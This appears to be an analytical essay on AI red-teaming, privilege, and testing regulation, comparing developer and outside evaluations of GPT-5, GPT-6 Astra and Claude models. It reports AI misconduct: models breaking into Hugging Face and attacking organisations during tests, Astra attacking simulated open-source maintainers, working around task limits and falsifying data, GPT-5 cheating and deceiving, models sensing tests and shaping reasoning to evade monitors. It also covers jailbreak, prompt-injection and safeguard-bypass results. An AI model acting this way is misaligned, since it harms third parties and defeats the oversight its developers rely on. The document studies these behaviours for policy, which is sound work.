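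Schwarcz and colleagues would not extend this protection to tests done before a breach. They found little sign that companies were avoiding such tests, and they feared that privilege would hide evidence of carelessness. Both points weaken the case for privilege in red teaming, but their interviews could have missed part of the problem because they did not include companies' own general counsel, who might have known about tests that never took place. One outside lawyer did say that the lack of privilege discouraged testing and candour.

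The disagreement depends on whether privilege leads enough additional companies to test to make up for the repairs lost when engineers hear less. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 companies each have ten faults that a test would find. Without privilege, 60 companies test and their engineers repair eight faults each, for a total of 480. With privilege, 90 test, but the engineers hear less and repair only five each, for a total of 450. Privilege has increased the faults found from 600 to 900 but reduced the number repaired. If the engineers had repaired six each, the total would have been 540, and privilege would have done more good than harm.

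To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many companies test and how many faults remain some months later. They could compare companies under courts that follow the FirstEnergy decision with similar companies elsewhere, before and after the decision. Privilege would have a stronger case if the added protection led to more testing and fewer remaining faults, but its critics would have a stronger case if testing stayed the same and more faults remained. A large developer could also send a random half of its red-team reports through its lawyers and the rest straight to its engineers, then have a second team check which faults remained. This would show how lawyers' control of a report affects repairs, but not whether the developer would have ordered the test without privilege.

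## What happens when the law requires an AI test?

A company that fears what a red-team report might reveal can decide not to order one, unless the law makes testing compulsory. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to publish results cannot discourage testing if the government dictates exactly which tests companies run. Most AI laws leave companies more freedom, so they may still be able to choose an easy test, argue that the law does not cover them, or publish very little.

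China requires companies to test chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public. New York City requires employers to have some hiring software audited for bias. The European Union and California regulate the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's law has the clearest red-teaming requirement because it requires these developers to carry out and document adversarial tests. The rules in China, New York City and California show how companies respond to other kinds of required tests and reports.

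| Regime | Who reads the results | Who sets the test | What failing can cost | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing rules | Regulators | The state sets topics and pass marks, and the company writes the questions | The right to offer the service | Facts about the service, but no test scores |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Job applicants, the public and a city agency | The city sets the calculation, and an outside auditor does it | No pass mark; fines of up to $1,500 per violation for skipping a required audit or notice | A summary of the audit |
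| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | The developer, with outside evaluators in many cases | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | At most, summaries |
| California's SB 53 | The public and a state office | The developer | No pass mark; up to $1 million per violation for breaking disclosure duties or its own published commitments | Its risk framework and a summary of results for each new model |

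### China's question banks

A Chinese company must file a generative AI service with the authorities before launch if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The current national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out the test. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, leaks of trade secrets and privacy violations. The company writes at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks and updates them at least once a month. An assessor, who may work for the company, picks at least 1,000 of the questions at random. At least 90% of the model's answers must contain none of these risks.

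The company also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's history, beliefs and ethnic groups, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse anything sensitive.

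This test is highly predictable because the company knows the topics and the pass marks, and it writes the questions. The standard also suggests that companies collect questions that make the model give risky answers, use them to improve the model and then test it again. The rules for building the question banks don't require a company to keep its training questions out of the final test.

Training a model on its known failures is ordinary repair work, but it makes the test score misleading if the repair works only for the exact questions used. Suppose a model fails 300 of 2,000 questions, and the company trains it until it fails only 100. Its score rises from 85% to 95%, but users who word their questions differently may still get bad answers 15% of the time. The monthly updates reduce this problem only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

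The single pass mark also lets a model pass despite doing very badly on some risks. Fourteen of the 31 risks, including violations of privacy, need only 20 questions each. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a model that failed every question on nine of these risks and answered everything else safely would score about 91% and would usually pass. The retailer's chatbot, which refused 98% of adversarial prompts while its refund function stayed open to fraud, would easily have passed a test like this.

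The test is strict in one respect, because it scores the model's raw answers before any filter removes the bad ones. Companies that must pass it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard. That gave them a chance to argue for low pass marks, but they also know a lot about how such models fail.

The written standard may make the process look more predictable than it is. In July 2024, when earlier rules applied, the Financial Times reported that officials from China's internet regulator were also questioning companies' models in person. An employee of one company said it had failed at first without a clear explanation, asked other companies for advice, and passed after months of guessing and adjusting. The company seems to have put its effort into finding out what the officials wanted, although accountability research suggests that people think more critically when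 they don't know their audience's views.

The standard supports the claim about surprises better than the other two. A company that follows it must look for 31 kinds of fault but need not look for any others. It is harder to tell whether companies also write easy questions. They do not have to publish their scores, so outsiders cannot check whether the results cluster just above 90%, as pollution readings clustered just below the limit in Gujarat. In the introduction to its translation of the standard, CSET also doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

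### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use software to help choose whom to hire or promote. Each year, an independent auditor must compare how the software treats applicants of different sexes and races, and the employer must post a summary online. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If the software selects 50% of men and 40% of women, for example, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, but US regulators have long treated a figure below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. A low ratio could therefore help a rejected applicant who sues.

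Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers and the required notice to applicants from 13. The others may not have broken the law, because the law covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An outsider who finds no audit report cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that its software is exempt, or uses no such software. The researchers call this "null compliance".

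Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The researchers suggest that employers' freedom to decide whether the law applies may explain this too. An employer that gets a bad result could give its recruiters more say, conclude that the law no longer applies and publish nothing. Suppose that honest and thorough auditors test the software of 100 employers, and that 60 get ratios above 0.8 and 40 get lower ones. If 30 of the 60 publish their results but only two of the 40 do, 94% of the published audits will have ratios above 0.8, compared with 60% of all audits.

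It is also possible that most hiring software really does have ratios above 0.8, or that employers stopped using software that did badly, which the law's supporters would count as a success. Researchers would need the audits that employers never published to tell these explanations apart.

Auditors also have some freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let them decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can leave out data from certain periods as long as the report says so. A careful reader can then at least see the choice, as the persuasion model assumes. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found that auditors struggled to get data and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Because the law defined its terms vaguely,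 auditors, software vendors and employers largely decided what it meant in practice.

The law may also encourage auditors to sell a narrower audit. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe how their auditing company adapted its broader bias audit to the law's requirements and built software to automate the adapted version. A minimum legal test can thus become a product of its own, but this example does not show that any client bought it instead of the broader audit. Some clients might otherwise have bought no audit.

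The city agency that enforces the law seems to have overlooked many problems. In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the agency's work. The auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the agency had missed, while the agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

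The comptroller's review worked much like a backcheck of the agency. The violations are only potential, and they are weak evidence of how rigorous the audits were. But no employer had hired the agency, so audit capture by a paying client cannot explain what it missed. An official reader can also weaken a required test just by not reading it very closely.

### What developers tell the European AI Office

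The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

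Under the code, a developer sends its framework for managing risk to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer also sends a report on each model, normally before release. The public gets only summaries, and only when publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Developers can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive business information.

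This arrangement lets a developer show officials the exact text of an attack without giving it to criminals. But the public may read a gentler account of a fault than the officials do. Comparing the two versions would be one of the best tests of the claim about safer wording, but only the developers and the AI Office have both.

The code usually requires outside evaluators to test the model in addition to the developer's own staff. A developer can go without them if it has searched and found nobody qualified, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second exception avoids needless repetition, but the developer is the first to judge whether the model is as safe as the earlier one. New York employers similarly decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Unlike them, the developer has to justify its decision to the AI Office,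 so a regulator at least learns that no outsider tested the model.

Developers must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which should help catch problems that China's list of risks does not cover. Officials can check that this testing took place, but it is much more difficult to check how hard the testers looked.

The Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules since August 2026, and its first inquiries concern tests that went wrong. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By October, the AI Office was looking into both companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). As of December 6, the Commission had only asked for information and was assessing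 the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could follow in December or January.

Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, the regulator may not see a developer's harshest internal tests. The developer's engineers could attack their own models without creating evidence for an investigation, but nobody outside the company would check whether the tests were safe to run.

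Other developers may conclude from the inquiries that disclosing what happens in their tests is risky. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced the incidents themselves, so fines would make disclosure look expensive. Staying silent is also risky, because a company whose systems an AI model has entered may discover the intrusion and make it public. The Commission is also asking about damage to outsiders, which is different from punishing a developer for finding a fault in its own model.

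### California's law on published promises

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for a policy framework (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The law that followed, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also summarise those assessments and their results and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and dangerous details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

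SB 53 does not specify which tests developers must run. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, however, says in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

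The state can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, which gives the framework some force but also gives the developer a reason to promise little. A developer that promises three weeks of red teaming before every release breaks the law if it stops after two, while one that promises "appropriate testing" probably does not. FedRAMP noticed a similar habit among cloud providers. Competition may discourage vague promises, since customers and journalists can compare frameworks and embarrass a developer that makes them.

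Large developers must also send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that this could become a formality, because the summaries are due even when nothing has changed. That is less likely if officials read them more closely than Gujarat's regulator read its audit reports.

System cards are the safety and capability reports that developers publish with their models. One way to judge SB 53 would be to compare the cards of developers it fully covers with those of similar developers just below its threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue, though there are few of either. Simply comparing cards from before and after January 2026, when the law took effect, would be misleading because models became much more capable over the same period and the EU's code was coming into force.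 Longer cards might reflect more testing, more capabilities to test or more cautious lawyers.

### Is a weak required test better than none?

Supporters of these laws can reply that an easy test still finds more than no test. In the earlier calculation with invented costs, the developer's easy test saved engineers 1.6 per system, compared with 4.8 for a perfect test. Suppose a law leads every company to run only the easy test. Companies that would not have tested gain 1.6 each, and companies that would have run the perfect test lose 3.2. The law then does more good than harm if fewer than a third of companies would have run the perfect test without it.

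The case for a legal duty is therefore strongest where companies have done little testing. An employer that buys hiring software has no engineers to repair it and may never have thought of checking it for bias. A small Chinese chatbot company might not write 2,000 test questions unless it had to. But the largest AI developers were red teaming their models years before any of these laws applied. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn voluntary corporate commitments into ones the public can evaluate and the state can enforce. A law may mainly keep these developers from abandoning testing when competition gets tougher.

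A required test also doesn't have to replace a better one. A developer can run the legal test for the regulator and a harder one for its engineers, and then it loses only what it spends on the legal test. The risk of replacement is greatest when both tests come out of the same budget, or when managers take a pass as proof that no more testing is needed.

A second argument for required tests is that a fixed test could let the public compare companies, as the invented client choosing between five chatbot vendors needed to do. None of the four regimes fully allows this. In China, each company wrote its own questions, so a score of 95% for one model and 92% for another does not show which is safer. European and Californian developers largely design their own evaluations. New York comes closest because it has a single formula, but auditors can apply it to different periods of data, and most employers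 in the *Null Compliance* study had published nothing to compare.

To compare companies fairly, a regulator would need to give them all the same questions, keep the questions secret until the test, and replace them afterwards. This would cost more, and the regulator would need enough expertise to write good questions. The test would be harder to prepare for, but it would still find only the kinds of fault that the question writers had thought to look for.

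### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the federal government to go further than California. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's, limits on using AI to build stronger AI, and control over the general pace of development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the plan includes independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used to help develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases.

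Anthropic had published an earlier version in June. According to Quartz (2026), it would have required independent safety testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The tests would have covered biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and the use of AI to speed up AI development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also called on governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and ensure they have funding and enough access.

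Compulsory outside testing would close a gap in SB 53, which only requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A requirement alone would not make those evaluators independent, as Gujarat's compulsory audits showed. An American law could copy the system tested there by paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them to developers at random. If each developer could still choose its own evaluator, the law might mostly increase demand for lenient evaluators.

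Amodei also argues that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits, a view that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A developer that remained liable for faults its test had missed would benefit less from an easy pass and have more reason to look for those faults. It would also have more reason to worry about who might read its findings, so its lawyers might want more control over the reports.

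David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, which usually means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller rivals. The charge is plausible. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than a competitor starting from nothing. Companies that help write a test can also steer it towards risks they already handle well. VandeHei and Allen report that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. They may share a sincere fear, or the largest companies may share an interest in such limits.

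Other facts count against it. The thresholds in the June version would have exempted small companies, and a mandatory wait between models would probably hurt the leading developers most. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, which a company seeking one convenient rulebook would be unlikely to request. The plan also seems to have won little support elsewhere. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

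A rule can benefit both a company and the public, so Anthropic's interest in the plan does not show whether the tests would be good. Their quality would depend on factors such as who writes them, who picks the evaluators and whether a developer can see the questions in advance. If Congress left those decisions to developers, the charge of capture would be much stronger.

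## Do developers and outsiders get different results from the same AI model?

The case for compulsory outside testing is stronger if outsiders find faults that developers miss. Developers and outsiders have both published test results for a few AI models. If developers choose easier tests because their reports go to customers and regulators, outsiders who test the same model should tend to find more faults.

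These comparisons are limited because most reports have several readers. A developer publishes its system card for everyone, but many of the results come from tests that its engineers also use. An outside evaluator often reports to the developer before the public sees anything. A gap between two reports may therefore show that one test was harder, but not that the intended reader was the reason.

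### GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the company's own results and summarizes outside tests. Microsoft, which invests in OpenAI and sells its models, tested the model with its own red team. METR, a research nonprofit, studied whether the model could act dangerously on its own. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked the model's safeguards against biological weapons. Two AI security companies, Gray Swan and Pattern Labs, also took part in the testing. A third, SPLX, tested the model after its release without OpenAI's involvement.

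Most of these tests used the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, and many compared it with o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model.

| Tester | Main readers | Payer | Access and time | Tests | Result | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public, customers, regulators | OpenAI | Full access; time not given | Banned content, deception, dangerous skills | Near-perfect on an old content test, mixed on a new one | "Significant advances" on invented facts and flattery |
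| METR | Public, OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI gave access | Three weeks; some of the model's reasoning | Software tasks | Completed half of tasks that take a person about 2¼ hours | Catastrophic risk from autonomy unlikely |
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | Apparently Microsoft | Several weeks; several versions | Attacks in 18 areas of harm | At least as safe as o3 in most critical areas | One of OpenAI's safest models |
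| AISI | OpenAI, British government | British government | Unpublished details of the safeguards; work began in May | Attacks on biological safeguards | One attack passed every safeguard | None of its own in the card |
| Gray Swan | OpenAI | Not given | Its own testing platform; time not given | 28,367 attempts to get weapons information | 277 successes (0.98%) | None of its own in the card |
| Pattern Labs | OpenAI | Not given | 50 steps per challenge; time not given | 36 hacking challenges | Solved 25, but none of the four hardest | Limited help to a moderately skilled attacker |
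| SPLX | Possible customers | SPLX | Public model; days after release | Attack prompts | Poor scores, especially without added instructions | Nearly unusable for businesses as supplied |

OpenAI's near-perfect score is weak evidence about GPT-5 because the test was saturated, meaning models scored so close to the maximum that it could no longer distinguish better ones from worse ones. OpenAI admitted this in the card and planned to stop publishing the results. It also reported a harder test, based on conversations like those of real users, on which the faster version of GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o in several areas. The drops for threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation were too large to attribute to chance, although OpenAI judged the sexual content to be of low severity.

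A developer that only wanted a good score would have had little reason to replace a test its models always passed. But OpenAI still published the results of the easy test, and a customer who skipped the explanation could have taken them as strong evidence of safety.

OpenAI and the outside testers largely agreed on several questions. OpenAI's monitoring flagged deception in about 2.1% of GPT-5's responses in conversations typical of real use, compared with 4.8% for o3. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used scenarios designed to provoke it and got rates of about 4% for GPT-5 and 8% for o3. Both found that GPT-5's rate was roughly half of o3's. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, agreed with OpenAI that GPT-5 was about as capable as o3 in biology.

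In OpenAI's hacking tests, GPT-5 performed about as well as o3, but in tests by Pattern Labs, an outside evaluator, it solved several challenges that o3 could not. Both organizations concluded that GPT-5 did not pose a serious hacking risk. They used different challenges, which could explain the gap.

Microsoft reported that GPT-5 sometimes failed to recognise or respond well to people in mental or emotional distress, a weakness OpenAI had not measured in its own part of the system card. OpenAI wrote that the finding matched what it had seen in earlier models, and that its own tests in this area were still in development. Microsoft reported the problem despite its commercial interest in GPT-5, so testers with a stake in a good result aren't always lenient.

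METR's account and OpenAI's also differ slightly in wording. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found "many cases of the model cheating". OpenAI's summary mentions only that METR's full report includes "examples" of such behaviour. However, METR also mainly emphasised the low risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI told readers where to find the examples.

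The largest gap concerned the safeguards against biological weapons. OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology, who spent about 380 hours attacking the model over ten days. They reported 46 possible ways around its safeguards, but OpenAI judged that only three gave practically useful information and that its monitoring system would have blocked those. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, found a possible way past the monitoring in 80 hours, but using it made the model's answers much worse. AISI found several that didn't reduce the quality of the answers, and one of them got past every layer of protection. OpenAI said it was fixing the fault, and that anyone who had tried to develop the attack would have triggered many warnings and eventually a ban.

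AISI had an advantage because OpenAI had given it unpublished details of how the monitoring worked. Its work also resembled engineering red teaming. It had attacked OpenAI's safeguards every week since May, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025), which summarises an OpenAI announcement. The same page describes two faults that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in ChatGPT Agent, another OpenAI product. An attack using them worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. So a government tester can find serious faults when the developer shares information and wants to repair them.

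CAISI also tested GPT-5, but OpenAI's system card gives none of CAISI's results. Readers can't tell whether CAISI found nothing important or found something that neither it nor OpenAI wanted to publish.

### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The table compares OpenAI's own tests with three outside tests summarised in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's previous leading model.

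| Tester | Main readers | Payer | Access and time | Tests | Result | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public, customers, regulators | OpenAI | Full access; time not given | Whether Astra respects limits in hacking and office tasks | No attacks on off-limits systems, but it worked around 19% of milder barriers | Better aligned than Sol |
| AISI | OpenAI, British government, public | British government | Astra's reasoning; time not given | Simulated hacking exercises | Malicious acts against outsiders in 60 of 499 runs | More unsanctioned attacks than earlier OpenAI models |
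| Apollo | OpenAI, public | Not given | Three days, two with the model's reasoning | Deception and sabotage in six settings | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task | Little evidence either way |
| Gray Swan | OpenAI, public | Not given | Version with safeguards; time not given | 1,810 prompt-injection attacks | 8.5% success within 15 attempts | More robust than Sol |

OpenAI and AISI disagreed most about whether Astra stays within the limits of a task. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking puzzles and planted a shortcut in a nearby system that was off limits. Sol seriously attacked that system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. AISI simulated a hard hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 12% of runs, Astra took malicious actions against simulated outsiders, such as the volunteers who maintain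 free software. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, this fell to 2 runs in 500.

OpenAI and AISI also reached opposite conclusions about whether Astra behaved better than earlier models. OpenAI told the public that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. On September 28, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Both statements can be true, because a new model can break some restrictions less often and others more often.

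OpenAI published AISI's figures in the card, along with a warning that a perfect score on its own test did not show that Astra would respect every limit. But the card begins with the seven points that OpenAI considers most important, which include Astra's better record at staying within its authorised scope but not AISI's finding. A reader who stopped there would get a more favourable impression than one who reached the section on outside tests. AISI's comparison with earlier models came out 25 days after the card, so OpenAI may not have had it in time.

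Developers do publish some faults that they could have left out. The same opening summary reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which safety staff and monitoring software read to catch misbehaviour. In one comparison of reasoning of similar length, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI warned that models like Astra could evade this monitoring if someone pushed them to. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

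The gap probably exists because each tester prepared for the kind of incident it knew about. OpenAI built its test after its models had broken into Hugging Face, while AISI based its simulation on recent cases in which models had attacked free-software projects. OpenAI's test may have been just as demanding for the kind of fault it targeted.

### Two problems with harder tests

OpenAI has continued to retire saturated tests. For Astra, it dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. It reported that another test was also saturated, at 99.99%. To keep its tests difficult, OpenAI builds some of them from prompts that earlier models failed on.

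Building tests from prompts that beat older models makes the tests harder but can exaggerate progress. Suppose an old and a new model each fail 5% of 10,000 prompts, but on different prompts. A test made from the old model's 500 failures would give the old model 0% and the new one 100%, even though they are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges that older models score badly on its collection of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) partly because it chose prompts designed to beat them. Gray Swan's attacks may have a similar bias, since they came from contests held in the first months of 2026, before Astra's release.

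Differences in counting also make results hard to compare. In OpenAI's own prompt-injection test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, so about one in 500 worked. Gray Swan's figure of 8.5%, about 40 times as high, is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. At the attack success rate in OpenAI's test, at least one of 15 attempts would work about 3% of the time. The difference in counting therefore explains much of the gap, but Gray Swan's attacks still succeeded more often.

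The comparison is reversed for the earlier model, Sol. Its score of 96.23% on OpenAI's test implies about a 44% chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts, compared with 27% on Gray Swan's test. These estimates are rough because they assume that each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, but they give no sign that OpenAI's test was consistently easier. Astra may have improved more on OpenAI's test partly because OpenAI had trained it against the same kind of automated attacker that the test used.

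Defences that did well in their authors' own tests have often done much worse when other people tested them. AISI found that every system it tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025), but that finding doesn't compare AISI's results with the developers'.

### Who gains from an alarming result?

Commercial testers can gain from reassuring or alarming results, depending on who pays them. A tester hired by a developer may prefer reassuring results because it wants to be hired again. A tester that sells protection to the developer's customers has reason to worry them, and it can use a new model to get publicity.

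The reports on GPT-5 fit this pattern. Gray Swan and Pattern Labs, which worked with OpenAI, produced fairly reassuring results, while SPLX, which did not, called the bare model nearly unusable for businesses. Part of the difference comes from the setup, since the model scored worst when SPLX left out the instructions a business normally gives a chatbot, such as what it may discuss. OpenAI also said that its monitoring system would have blocked 58 of the 60 successful Gray Swan attacks it reviewed, and that the other two were scoring mistakes.

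Both setups are valid. A business that plans to build a product on GPT-5 needs to know how the bare model behaves, while someone using ChatGPT cares about the complete product. But a headline about one can easily mislead readers who need to know about the other.

Vendors found similar material in the Astra tests. Socket, a company that sells protection against attacks on shared software, published Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The headline is accurate, but it omits two reasons to doubt the attacks. The maintainers were simulated, and the behaviour almost disappeared when the instructions ruled out using the internet. OpenAI's opening summary, by contrast, does not mention the attacks.

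### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Each company also had results for its own models on the same tests, which makes this exchange more useful than most pairs of reports.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own Claude models or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were too willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful plans. OpenAI had not stressed this problem in its own reports and had released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Anthropic also found that nearly all the models from both companies, except o3, tended to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

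OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 on jailbreak tests. In tests of factual knowledge, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which kept them from inventing facts but made them less useful. Anthropic's system card for the two models mainly covered misuse and how the models behaved when given more independence, and contained little about such refusals.

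Neither company's models did consistently worse on the other's tests, which suggests that the companies did not design tests to suit their own models. OpenAI's o3 did well on Anthropic's tests, and Claude did well on some of OpenAI's. The tests found different faults mainly because the companies had different interests, and Anthropic concentrated on how models behave in long simulated situations.

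The two companies were also unusual readers of each other's reports. As rivals, each could gain from an embarrassing finding about the other's model, but a harsh report might have provoked one in return. And because the models were already on sale, no finding could delay a launch. A similar exchange before release would better test whether companies are more lenient with a model when a bad result would cost them money.

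### What developers choose to report

System cards can also mislead by leaving subjects out. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared what developers and outsiders published on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the treatment of the workers who label data. They examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored the detail on each subject from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough information to understand the test and its result). Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while third-party sources averaged 2.64.

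Part of this gap probably comes from how Reuel and colleagues collected reports. They found third-party sources by searching for each subject, so they included a paper on bias because it had tested for bias. They included a developer's report because it accompanied a model, and gave it a zero on any subject it skipped. The scores also measure how fully a report describes a test, not how hard the test was. They left out joint evaluations with organisations such as AISI, METR and Apollo because those dealt with other dangers.

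Their interviews with ten people from organisations that develop models give more detail about the influence of readers. One person at a company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company played down bias because of the political climate. Another interviewee said business customers worry about their reputations, so companies concentrate on offensive content. Offensive content was also the subject that reports covered most consistently.

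These accounts suggest that outside readers affect which subjects developers test. Developers seem to do more testing on subjects that customers and regulators ask about, which is evidence against the idea that compliance always weakens testing. Subjects that no powerful reader asks about may get little attention. For example, only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned the treatment of data workers, and outsiders can't easily report on this themselves because only the developer has the facts.

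Developers' reporting has also become less detailed in some areas. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Environmental reporting has fallen sharply since late 2023, which suggests developers once had the information and chose to stop publishing it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also compares several developers' system cards on how open and checkable they are, but it does not test the models.

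### Which differences hold up?

Two testers can get different results because they tested different versions of a model. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz complains that many of the results in the system card OpenAI published with o1 in December 2024 came from an earlier, weaker version. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon confirmed this for some of the tests and said the released version was better. Roon added that the tests of dangerous abilities were "more intended to certify that models are not dangerous" than to show off what the models could do.

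That remark is some of the most direct evidence that a developer takes less care over a test meant to certify safety, but it is only one employee's comment on social media, and OpenAI did not give Mowshowitz a substantive answer. The case also shows how a difference between model versions can be mistaken for a lenient test. If the developer tests an early version and an outsider tests the final one, the outsider may find more dangerous abilities even if both use the same test.

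Differences in access can lead either developers or outsiders to find more. AISI probably found more in GPT-5 because it knew how the monitoring worked. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it also tests some models with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled, so its results may show what a model can do but not what an ordinary user would see. In another study, AISI found that letting AI agents use more computing power raised their measured ability. A developer with more computing power than an outsider could therefore find more, even using the same tasks.

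Apollo's report on Astra shows the effect of limited time, as Apollo had only three days. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in 50.6% of samples. It falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one task, compared with 36% for Sol, which seems to support OpenAI's view that the model had improved. But Apollo concluded that low rates like this were not strong evidence about Astra's behaviour, because the model might have behaved well only because it was being tested.

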